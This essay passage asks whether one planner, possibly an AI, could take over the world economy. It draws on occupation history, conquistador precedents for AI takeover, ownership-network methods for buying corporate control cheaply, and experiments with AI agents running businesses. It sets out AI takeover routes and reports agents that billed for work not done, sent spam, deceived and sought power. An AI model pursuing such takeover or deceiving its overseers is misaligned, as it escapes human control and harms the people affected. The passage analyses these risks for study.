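In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued, mainly from the record of occupied Europe, that a developed economy can make a conquered country easier to exploit. It gives the occupier more ways to coerce people, such as cutting off their fuel, wages or rail transport, and people with more to lose have better reasons to cooperate. Many scholars had thought that modern nationalism makes industrial countries too troublesome to exploit. Liberman estimated that a conquered industrial country is worth at least half as much economically to a ruthless conqueror as a committed ally. Occhino and colleagues note that he blamed the fall in output under German occupation on shortages of raw materials rather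 than resistance.

Another of his cases is the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, which French and Belgian troops occupied in January 1923 to collect unpaid reparations. The German government paid miners and railwaymen to stop work, and coal deliveries collapsed. The government printed the money to pay them, which helped destroy the currency, and it gave up in September. The mine owners then agreed to resume coal deliveries. A whole population with its government's support could therefore stop an occupier from extracting much, but only for about eight months.

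Liberman's claim is about industrial economies under ruthless occupiers, so Chechnya, Gaza and Bosnia are weak counterexamples. Danchev raises them in *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of the book, when he asks whether conquest pays in such places. The political scientist Stephen Brooks made a better objection in 1999, arguing that advanced economies now depend on skilled people who must use their initiative and on companies that can take their investment elsewhere. It is harder for an occupier to tell whether a software engineer is trying than to count tonnes of coal. An AI planner would have the same difficulty unless it could do the engineer's job itself, but if it controlled every country, companies would have nowhere else to take their investment.

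Liberman's wartime cases also cover only short periods. France's economy shrank while it was paying Germany, and Germany could not have kept taking half of France's output for decades.

Some occupiers have failed altogether. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, contrasts the American failure in Iraq from 2003 to 2008 with the Allied occupation of France from 1815 to 1818, which achieved its aims. He explains the difference mainly by how much the local elite stands to lose by complying. In Iraq, the occupation authority removed much of the state apparatus it could have governed through when, within weeks of the invasion, it dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of armed men lost their pay, and some joined the insurgency.

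### The Treuhandanstalt

On 1 July 1990 a single public agency, the Treuhandanstalt or Treuhand, came to own nearly all of East Germany's industry. East Germany transferred its state enterprises to the agency by law, without military force, and the reunified German government then took over the agency. *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk, 2023) counts more than 10,000 companies with about 4 million employees, while IAB-Forum gives about 8,500 companies. Counts differ partly because the agency split up large conglomerates. Its final register listed 12,874 firms.

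The Treuhand owned the firms but did not know what they were worth. In autumn 1990 its president, Detlev Rohwedder, put their value at about 600 billion marks. The opening balance sheet showed a shortfall of 250 billion. The firms had old equipment and too many workers, and they were losing their customers in the Soviet Union just as a currency reform and wage rises increased their costs. One study of 183 of the larger exporters found that all but one spent more making their goods than they earned from them.

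By law, the Treuhand had to sell competitive firms as fast as possible and close the rest. Each firm had to submit a balance sheet and a business plan. A committee of auditors, managers and bankers advised the agency's board, which usually followed the advice. The committee graded the larger firms from one (profitable and not in need of restructuring) to six (beyond saving). The Berlin headquarters handled most firms with over 1,500 employees, and fifteen branch offices handled the smaller ones. The agency negotiated each sale directly and asked buyers for promises of jobs and investment as well as money.

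By the end of 1994 the Treuhand had sold almost 60% of its firms and closed about 30%. Most of the others went to local councils or to owners from whom the state had once taken them. Mergele and colleagues find that firms with higher revenue per worker were more likely to be sold, fetched higher prices, and were more likely to survive for the next 20 years. They also estimate that about as many firms would have survived for ten years if the agency had simply sold the most productive ones. The headquarters did better than this rule and the branches did worse, possibly because the branches had less information and fewer resources. So an owner of thousands of unfamiliar firms could have sorted them about as well using a single survey measure of productivity as the agency did with a committee and fifteen offices.

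Sorting firms is much easier than running them, but the Treuhand did not have enough people even to sort them. Its headquarters alone needed about 2,000 experienced specialists within a few months, or roughly one for every five firms, when a big West German bank had no more than 25 people who knew about privatisation. At that ratio, a planner that took over 100 million firms would need 20 million specialists. There are not that many human specialists, but an AI that could do the work might run 20 million copies of itself if it had enough computers.

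The Treuhand ended with a loss of 256 billion marks, which the federal government covered. bpb's *Bilanz der Treuhandanstalt* (2020) gives about 70 billion in income, 350 billion in spending and a deficit of roughly 270 billion. Buyers promised to keep or create only 1.1 million jobs, compared with the 4 million that existed in 1990. According to the online encyclopedia WordDisk, 2.5 million employees lost their jobs, though many of those jobs would have disappeared under any owner. Workers went on hunger strike, and terrorists murdered Rohwedder in 1991. Thirty years later, only about a tenth of East Germans thought the agency had done well.

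Despite all this, the agency finished in under five years, backed by the law, the police and West Germany's taxpayers. A planner that owned the whole world's economy would have no outside taxpayers to cover such a loss, but it could keep the firms running without having to find a buyer for each one.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI might take over the world from a weak starting position.

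Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He entered the Aztec capital as a guest, took the emperor hostage, and ruled through him for some months. In 1520 the inhabitants drove him out, and his force suffered heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa, in an ambush. Atahualpa had an army of about 40,000 nearby and, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, thought he had little to fear. After the ambush, the army held back, probably for fear that the Spaniards would kill him. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa, collected a huge ransom, executed him, and later ruled through puppet emperors.

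Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1507 and 1515 he seized several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them. He suggests that the invaders also won through skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI would have no such experience, but he thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. He also pictures the conflict as people with AI advisers against people without them, with the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

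Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed an Aztec emperor and huge numbers of his subjects in late 1520, between Cortés's expulsion and his return. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor too, and the civil war over the succession was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three history books, and points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success.

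I would keep the caveat for the two American cases.

 

The timing in Mexico supports the critics, since Cortés lost the capital before the epidemic and took it afterwards. Afonso's record shows that a small force can sometimes win without disease, but he aimed only to hold ports, not to rule the empires behind them.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny force beat an empire. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army in the final assault on the Aztec capital. The historian Matthew Restall has argued that the story of a handful of brilliant adventurers is a myth, and that local peoples were fighting their own war against the Aztecs with Spanish help. This offers little reassurance about a takeover by one agent, because the allies supplied nearly all the soldiers and Spain still ended up ruling them, in breach of the treaties it had signed.

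Kokotajlo also answers the charge that he picked only successes. He says that three such conquests by people from one small region in one period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that he had not heard of Afonso until he guessed that a third case must exist and looked for it. But someone who looks for a successful conqueror will tend to find one. He adds that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, which is wrong. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539, and about half came out four years later, having conquered nothing. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to rival traders.

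De Soto had served under Pizarro and used the same method of taking chiefs hostage. It worked for only a few days at a time, because each chief ruled a small area. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who also had no single ruler, kept most of their land out of Spanish hands for more than two centuries. The Aztec and Inca empires were easier to take over because their people already paid tribute to a central ruler. The Spaniards left many local lords in place to continue collecting tribute and supplying forced labour, including for the silver mines. Even so, they took 40 years to put down the last Inca resistance.

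### How far the pattern extends

The controllers in these cases usually took over quickly, though not always cheaply, and then relied on the officials or managers already in place. Their attempts to direct work in more detail, such as Hastings's tax auctions and Sauckel's labour draft, tended to go badly. In the American war economy, Washington also relied on existing managers, rationing three metals and leaving firms to run themselves.

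These are also the cases that people remember. Historians write far more about Plassey than about plots that someone betrayed before they could be carried out, and a failed attempt to take over an industry may leave no record. The cases therefore show that a small group can gain control of a large system, but they provide almost no evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

Conquerors relied on local people mainly because they had too few trained and trusted staff of their own. An AI that could copy itself might not have this shortage, and it could then replace managers who refused to cooperate, as the SS did with the Dutch police command. That would remove one of the few checks that worked in occupied France. But an AI still short of computers or robots would depend on human managers at least as much as the East India Company did. It might acquire some firms without force, by buying enough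 shares to control them, but it would still need people to run them.

None of these controllers held the whole world, and outsiders limited most of them. Parliament took charge of the East India Company, and the Allies liberated western Europe. A planner that controlled only some countries or industries would face the same danger from those it did not control. If it controlled all of them, no outside army or parliament would be left to intervene.

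## Evidence from large firms and ownership networks

Walmart has about 2.1 million employees, more than any other company, but only about 0.06% of the world's workers. If central control were always more efficient, some company should have grown far larger by now. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one big firm does not carry out all production.

His answer was that buying from other firms and giving orders inside a firm both have costs. A dairy that hires lorries has to find a haulier, agree a price and check the bill. It can avoid this by employing its own drivers, but then its managers have to supervise them, and managers with more to supervise make worse decisions. A firm stops growing when organising one more task itself would cost as much as paying another firm to do it.

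The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this theory to AI in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Five hundred years ago it was practically impossible to coordinate office work across thousands of people, so firms stayed small. Software has since made such coordination much easier, and Patel expects AI to make it easier still. But AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers and check contracts, which by Coase's reasoning would make firms smaller.

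### Control loss

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modeled control loss in hierarchies, which is the part of the leader's intention that is lost as orders and reports pass through the layers. In his model, every manager has the same number of subordinates, and each layer carries out only a fraction of what the layer above it intended.

If each manager can supervise ten subordinates, a planner directing 300 million firms would need nine layers, because eight reach only 100 million. If each layer passes on 90% of the planner's intent, about 39% (0.9^9) reaches the bottom.

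The same arithmetic can limit the size of an ordinary company. Suppose each worker costs £60,000 a year, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce £100,000 a year by doing exactly what the leader wanted. With four layers, 10,000 workers produce about £65,600 each and the firm makes £56 million. A fifth layer raises the workforce to 100,000, but they produce only about £59,000 each and the firm loses £95 million.

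Both results depend heavily on the 90% figure, which is assumed rather than measured. At 99% per layer, 91% of the planner's intent would get through all nine layers. If each manager could supervise 1,000 firms, the planner would need only three layers, and 73% would get through even at 90% per layer.

The number of layers also grows slowly as a firm gets larger. With ten subordinates per manager, Walmart would need seven layers to reach its staff, and a firm employing all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would need ten. If each layer passes on 90% of the intent, 48% would reach the bottom of Walmart and 35% the bottom of the world-sized firm. Walmart works well enough, so the model gives little reason to think that three more layers would make a firm unworkable. However, the model treats every order as equally easy to pass on, and a world-sized firm would have to run drug trials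 and shipyards as well as shops.

Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 large American companies and found that the number of levels between the chief executive and the division heads fell by about a quarter between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. Fewer levels need not mean more central direction. In a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where networks made it easier to consult headquarters. AI does both, so it could increase or reduce local autonomy.

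### Central direction in shops

The clearest cases of technology moving decisions to headquarters come from retail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the system that the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built in the 1980s. It used forecasts of customer numbers to generate instructions for each shop on when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to push, and whether to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Headquarters was directing the shops in the full sense, although the business was very simple. The company still expanded too fast, and its lenders took control in the early 1990s.

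Walmart did something similar with far more products. From 1987 a private satellite network sent headquarters each shop's sales, item by item. By 1991 its Retail Link system was writing each shop's orders automatically and sharing the sales data with suppliers. Specialists at headquarters, not shop managers, chose what each shop would stock and how much of it. A leader with such data does not have to rely on reports passed up through seven layers, so errors need not build up as they do in Williamson's model.

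Walmart directs its shops but mostly does not direct the factories that supply them. It tells manufacturers what is selling and bargains over the price, but they decide how to make the goods. It also has rivals, and can compare its prices and products with theirs to see when it is doing badly.

Chains run in this way have taken over much of American retail. Single-shop businesses had about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% by 2025, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Technology was only one of the causes, since large chains also get lower prices from suppliers. Across the whole American private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has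 risen by only 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

There is much less direct evidence about AI. In 2025 the ten largest American companies made up about 38% of the stock market's value, twice their share in 2010. But share prices mainly reflect expected profits, and a valuable company may direct very little outside its own business. Most of the research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite concerns older information technology. Firms that invested heavily in it grew, mainly in sales rather than staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated.

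One owner can also acquire many small businesses without anyone reorganising them first. In an add-on deal, a company that a private-equity fund already owns buys another firm, often a smaller one in the same trade. These deals, which occur in trades from optometry to car washes, rose from 43% of private-equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

### The network of shareholdings

A planner that wanted to acquire large companies could start with the companies that own them. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) picked out 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database of about 30 million companies and shareholders, then traced every chain of shares leading to or from them. The network had 600,508 members and about a million shareholdings.

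They had to distinguish control from ownership. Suppose a family firm owns 60% of a bank, and the bank owns 60% of a steelmaker. The family firm indirectly owns 60% of 60%, or 36%, of the steelmaker. But the family firm can outvote everyone else at the bank, and the bank can outvote everyone else at the steelmaker, so the family firm controls both companies completely.

Vitali and colleagues' simplest rule gives a majority shareholder full control of a company and the other shareholders none. They then added up the revenue of all the companies each shareholder controlled, directly or through other companies. A simple sum would count the same revenue repeatedly when ownership forms a loop, such as when two companies own shares in each other, so they developed a method that corrects for this. They also tried rules that leave minority shareholders with some control, and found that control was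 about as concentrated.

737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. The ownership network had a core of 1,318 companies, each of which owned shares in all the others, directly or through chains of other companies. A group of 147 corporations in the core held nearly 40% of the total control and had almost full control over itself. About three-quarters of the core were financial companies.

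*Global ownership and corporate control networks* (Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli, 2017) covers 53.5 million companies in 208 countries. Fewer than 1% of parent companies had over 100 subsidiaries, but these accounted for more than half of global sales. A planner could therefore gain a claim on much of the world economy by acquiring a small fraction of its firms.

### Shares and command

The 147 corporations were not one agent. Vitali and colleagues say that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. They acknowledge the argument that financial institutions generally buy shares for the return rather than for control, but cite evidence that some use their influence. Asset managers hold most of their shares for clients, and an index fund has to hold every company in its index, so it can't threaten to sell. Lehman Brothers was among the 50 most powerful holders in the paper's 2007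 data and went bankrupt in 2008.

Even a majority shareholder does not usually give orders to managers. It elects directors, who appoint a chief executive, who depends on everyone below to carry out decisions. A planner that buys a company is therefore at the top of the hierarchy, but its orders still have to pass through every layer underneath.

A shareholder's power can also differ greatly from its stake. Say three shareholders own 49%, 48% and 3% of a company. No shareholder has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the holder of 3% has as much voting power as the holder of 49%. The standard measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the Shapley value applied to voting. It gives each shareholder a third of the power, because each creates the majority in a third of the orders in which they could join a coalition.

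*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of such measures, notes that an exact calculation for a whole ownership network would take exponential time, so researchers sample random orderings instead. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often each owner would end up controlling each firm. This kind of estimate is enough for a buyer that only wants to know whose support it needs.

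### The cheapest way to buy control

*Corporates' control strategies using network optimization* (Martins and Neves, 2017) examines which shares a buyer should purchase to control a chosen set of companies at the lowest cost. Suppose half of a company's shares are enough to control it, and a dairy is worth £100 million. Buying half the dairy directly costs £50 million. If a holding company worth £40 million already owns 30% of the dairy, the buyer can instead spend £20 million on half of the holding company, which gives it the votes of the whole 30% stake, and £20 million on another 20% of the dairy. It then controls both companies for £40 million.

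In the general model, a company j comes under the buyer's control if

z_j + Σ s_ij x_i ≥ α_j.

Here z_j is the share of company j that the buyer purchases, s_ij is the share of j that company i owns, and α_j is the share needed for control. x_i is 1 if the buyer controls company i and 0 otherwise. The solution is the least expensive set of purchases that brings all the targets under the buyer's control.

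Each x_i must be 0 or 1, so this is an integer program, and it is NP-hard. Suppose every target has two parent companies that each own 25% of it, 25% is enough for control, and the targets' own shares are too expensive to buy. If all the parents cost the same, the buyer has to find the smallest set of them that includes at least one parent of every target. This is the vertex cover problem, which is the plant problem with exactly two possible plants for every town.

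A related problem, target set selection, looks even less promising. Each member of a network joins once enough of its neighbours have joined, and the aim is to find the smallest starting group that brings in everybody. *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (2011) describes this as extremely hard even to approximate in general. But *On some tractable and hard instances for partial incentives and target set* (Ehard and Rautenbach, 2018) shows that a version of the problem is tractable on networks that resemble trees. In this version, the organiser can also pay members part of the way towards joining, much as a buyer can top up a stake. Many corporate groups resemble trees, with subsidiaries branching out below one parent, although Vitali and colleagues' core, which contains loops, does not.

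In practice, the calculation has not been the obstacle. In *Network control by a constrained external agent as a continuous optimization problem*, Nys, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2021) analysed 114 British biotechnology research companies and the roughly 1,000 companies connected to them by shareholdings, using the kind of step-by-step improvement that trains neural networks. A single run took about ten minutes on a laptop, though this method does not guarantee the best answer.

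They also used the model to test rules against foreign takeovers. A buyer free to purchase anything could gain nearly 80% control of the biotechnology companies. If the government banned direct purchases of those companies, the buyer could still gain up to 30% control through their shareholders. If the ban covered every British company, the buyer could gain only 4%.

The savings from indirect control may be smaller than they appear. Di Giacomo and Cenci (2018), in *Corporate control and ownership networks*, reworked one of Martins and Neves's cases, a company in a network of 748. Buying 25% of it, which counted as control in the model, would have cost about €8 billion. Martins and Neves's method found an indirect route that was 49% cheaper. Part of this saving came from a loop in which the buyer controlled one company with the help of a stake that it could vote only if it already controlled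 that company. Without the loop, the saving was 42%. When Di Giacomo and Cenci required 51% for control, the saving fell to 6%, and losing access to one company on the route would on average have eliminated it.

These models assume that the buyer can purchase everything at once without affecting prices, but heavy buying raises them, and shareholders who suspect a takeover will hold out for more. The world's listed companies are worth well over $100 trillion, so half their shares would cost more than $50 trillion even if prices stayed the same. A planner would need to be immensely rich already, or to make enough money from its first acquisitions to pay for the next.

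The models also leave out takeover law. In Britain, anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a listed company must normally offer to buy the rest, so a buyer may not be able to gain control cheaply with a minority stake. Governments can use the same kind of calculation to protect strategic companies from foreign control. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) considers Italy's "golden powers", which let the government block or restrict purchases of such companies. It shows how to compute the largest stake a buyer could take before a foreign company gained control of a protected one, including through chains and loops of ownership.

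Existing owners and managers may also resist by buying more shares, finding a friendlier buyer or going to court. This can make the purchase far more expensive or stop it, but it doesn't make the computation much harder.

### Firms made of copies

A company staffed by copies of one AI might avoid much of the cost that keeps human firms small. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can.

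Dai starts from the advantages of size, such as spreading fixed costs over more output and, when monopolies merge, no longer overcharging each other. Suppose one firm makes all the bottles and another sells all the bottled milk, and at a price of P pence people buy 120 − P thousand bottles of milk. If we ignore other costs, the bottle maker earns the most by charging 60p a bottle, and the dairy then charges 90p for the milk. They sell 30,000 bottles and make £27,000 between them. A single owner would supply the bottles internally at cost, charge 60p for the milk, sell 60,000 bottles and make £36,000, so profits would rise and customers would pay less.

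Human firms can't keep merging to collect such gains, because the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Dai attributes much of this cost to people wanting different things. Managers hide information, owners pay for audits, and employees spend effort on looking good. Copies of an AI that all served the same person could ask one another for the truth. Dai concludes that it might be most efficient for one AGI to control everything, and that a country that arranged this could outcompete the others.

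Patel describes how such a company might work, though he gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. In it, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central copy keeps absorbing what the others learn, and Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it. The company could also copy a successful team as a whole, which human companies can't do with their best divisions.

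In Williamson's terms, using copies of one agent would increase the fraction of intent carried through each layer and let each manager supervise more subordinates. Both effects depend on whether the copies share goals and understand one another, which researchers have begun to test with teams of AI agents.

### What copying would not fix

Coordination can be difficult even when interests don't conflict. In a discussion with Wei Dai below the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that in his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company.

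Rough arithmetic shows that this would affect copies too. Suppose each of 300 million firms sends a daily report of 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens. The leading models that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe could take in up to about a million tokens at once, enough for some 770 reports. If each copy condenses its 770 reports into one of the same length, the copies need three layers, while human managers need nine. But each of the 500 or so summaries that reach the top covers almost 600,000 firms in 1,000 words. The top copy can ask for more detail about any firm, but only if it knows which firm to ask about.

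Dai answered that the company could let each division run almost like a separate firm, with a chief executive who looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is a good reply to the claim that one owner could not hold everything together. It also replaces direction with steering, because most decisions would stay in the divisions. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger cost. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

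Delay would matter only where decisions must be made within milliseconds, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples of automated trading and drones in combat. In those cases, a planner could run a copy of itself on site, as long as the copy could act without waiting for approval.

The loss of outside competition is harder to deal with. Patel draws on Gwern Branwen's argument that a company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses in a market now provide. A firm that grew too large could keep scoring better on its own measures of success while its products got worse. Shah likewise thought merged divisions would lose the information that comes from seeing which companies succeed and fail, though he guessed the effect was small. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. But a division that is the only supplier of something can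 cover its mistakes by charging customers more, so its accounts may look healthy. The owner could keep two or three divisions competing in every trade, but would lose some of the savings from merging.

The law might also stop such a firm from forming. Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from gaining too much power, and worried more about governments that escaped their voters' control. Dai thought countries would relax their limits if centralised rivals pulled ahead. He acknowledged that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet planning would outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale for his own argument.

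Patel also warns of a danger that would exist even if the firm never took over its rivals. Its AI staff would share everything they knew, while its shareholders would know as little as shareholders do today, which he describes as "roughly nothing". Owners already find it hard to check on human managers. If the AIs had goals of their own, they could gain practical control of the company without buying any shares.

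## Experiments with AI agents that run businesses

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents real businesses to run, and most of those businesses have lost money. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email, a web browser and a bank card, and work for days or months without step-by-step instructions. The experiments are small, but they show how well an AI can run one business. Other experiments test whether copies of a model work together as smoothly as Dai and Patel expect.

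### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, refilled the fridge for an hourly fee.

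Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and gave discounts to people who argued. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This reversal is the mistake most relevant to coherent control, because a planner that forgets its own decisions can't coordinate them.

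Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, had a customer database and could always see what each item had cost. Anthropic also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most helpful changes.

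Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. This small test of steering went badly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved roughly eight times as many lenient requests as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Both accepted a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, and dropped it only when a human told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. A third agent, which made custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls, did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

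These agents were also easy to fool. Futurism reports that when the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a similar pair of agents with $1,000, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ran out of money. A planner that many people wanted to stop would face people trying much harder to fool it.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. Steel.dev, a website that tracks tests of agents, reports that in the first version, from 2025, some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and it rarely recovered. These failures were no more common when the model's working memory was full, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

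The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with a final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so the top model's balance was about a quarter of that.

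The agents' honesty has not improved as steadily as their profits. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but the later Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8. A planner that used such agents as managers could not assume that more profitable managers would report more truthfully.

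### Real shops and start-ups in 2026

Real businesses have been harder. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines with total revenue of over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 the lab signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open it and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is some way behind the best models.

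*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the store's AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It acted only after people at Andon Labs told it to check its rules and reconsider the worker. By September the shop had about $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk there called Luna a "decent manager" but said, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignored its instructions when he thought the sales floor needed him more. Andon Labs also put another agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, which did well in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

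Agents that start online businesses from scratch have done worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. One model billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, another sent unwanted emails to hundreds of job seekers, and almost all of them paused themselves for most of that time. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what they spent on the businesses.

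The newest test used the strongest public models. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs let three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

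| Model | Total sales made | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing the least. But the test lasted only 77 hours, and most businesses that people start would also show a loss after three days. There were no human competitors, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than people would have. The results also matter little for a planner that takes over existing firms, because those firms already have products, suppliers and customers.

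Some companies rely on AI for most of their work, but they usually have a human owner. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who use agents instead of staff for jobs such as answering sales emails and watching the accounts. The owner still decides what the company is for and can notice when an agent has gone wrong.

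### One agent against a team

A planner for many firms would need many copies of itself working at once. Whether a team beats a single agent depends on the task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites two studies of this question. In one, a single agent often matched a team of identical agents. In the other, which covered 260 controlled set-ups, coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

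Teams of agents do well when the work splits into independent pieces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. The team, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that could not communicate found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, but they could search only the core of each project. Within the core, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so the team's main advantage was that it could choose where to look.

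The agents did much worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online game in 12 hours. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that reached the final program fell steeply as teams grew, because agents abandoned changes that clashed. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only agents running the newer Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

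*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a team of AI agents pursues the same goals as a single agent. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

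The agents had to choose between saving lives and keeping costs down, because no one can do both in this test. It has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis, and catching 27 of those 28 costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. At an average of $1,000, the program can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the sepsis cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, running each version about 30 times per model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for the team than for the single agent, by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

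The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Each programmer worked on its own part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be somewhat high, because the model that searched the agents' transcripts for them had access to each run's outcome.

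Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better, although results varied across models. The most reliable remedy, much like the one human organisations use, was to name a safety lead and have the manager state the safety goals in writing.

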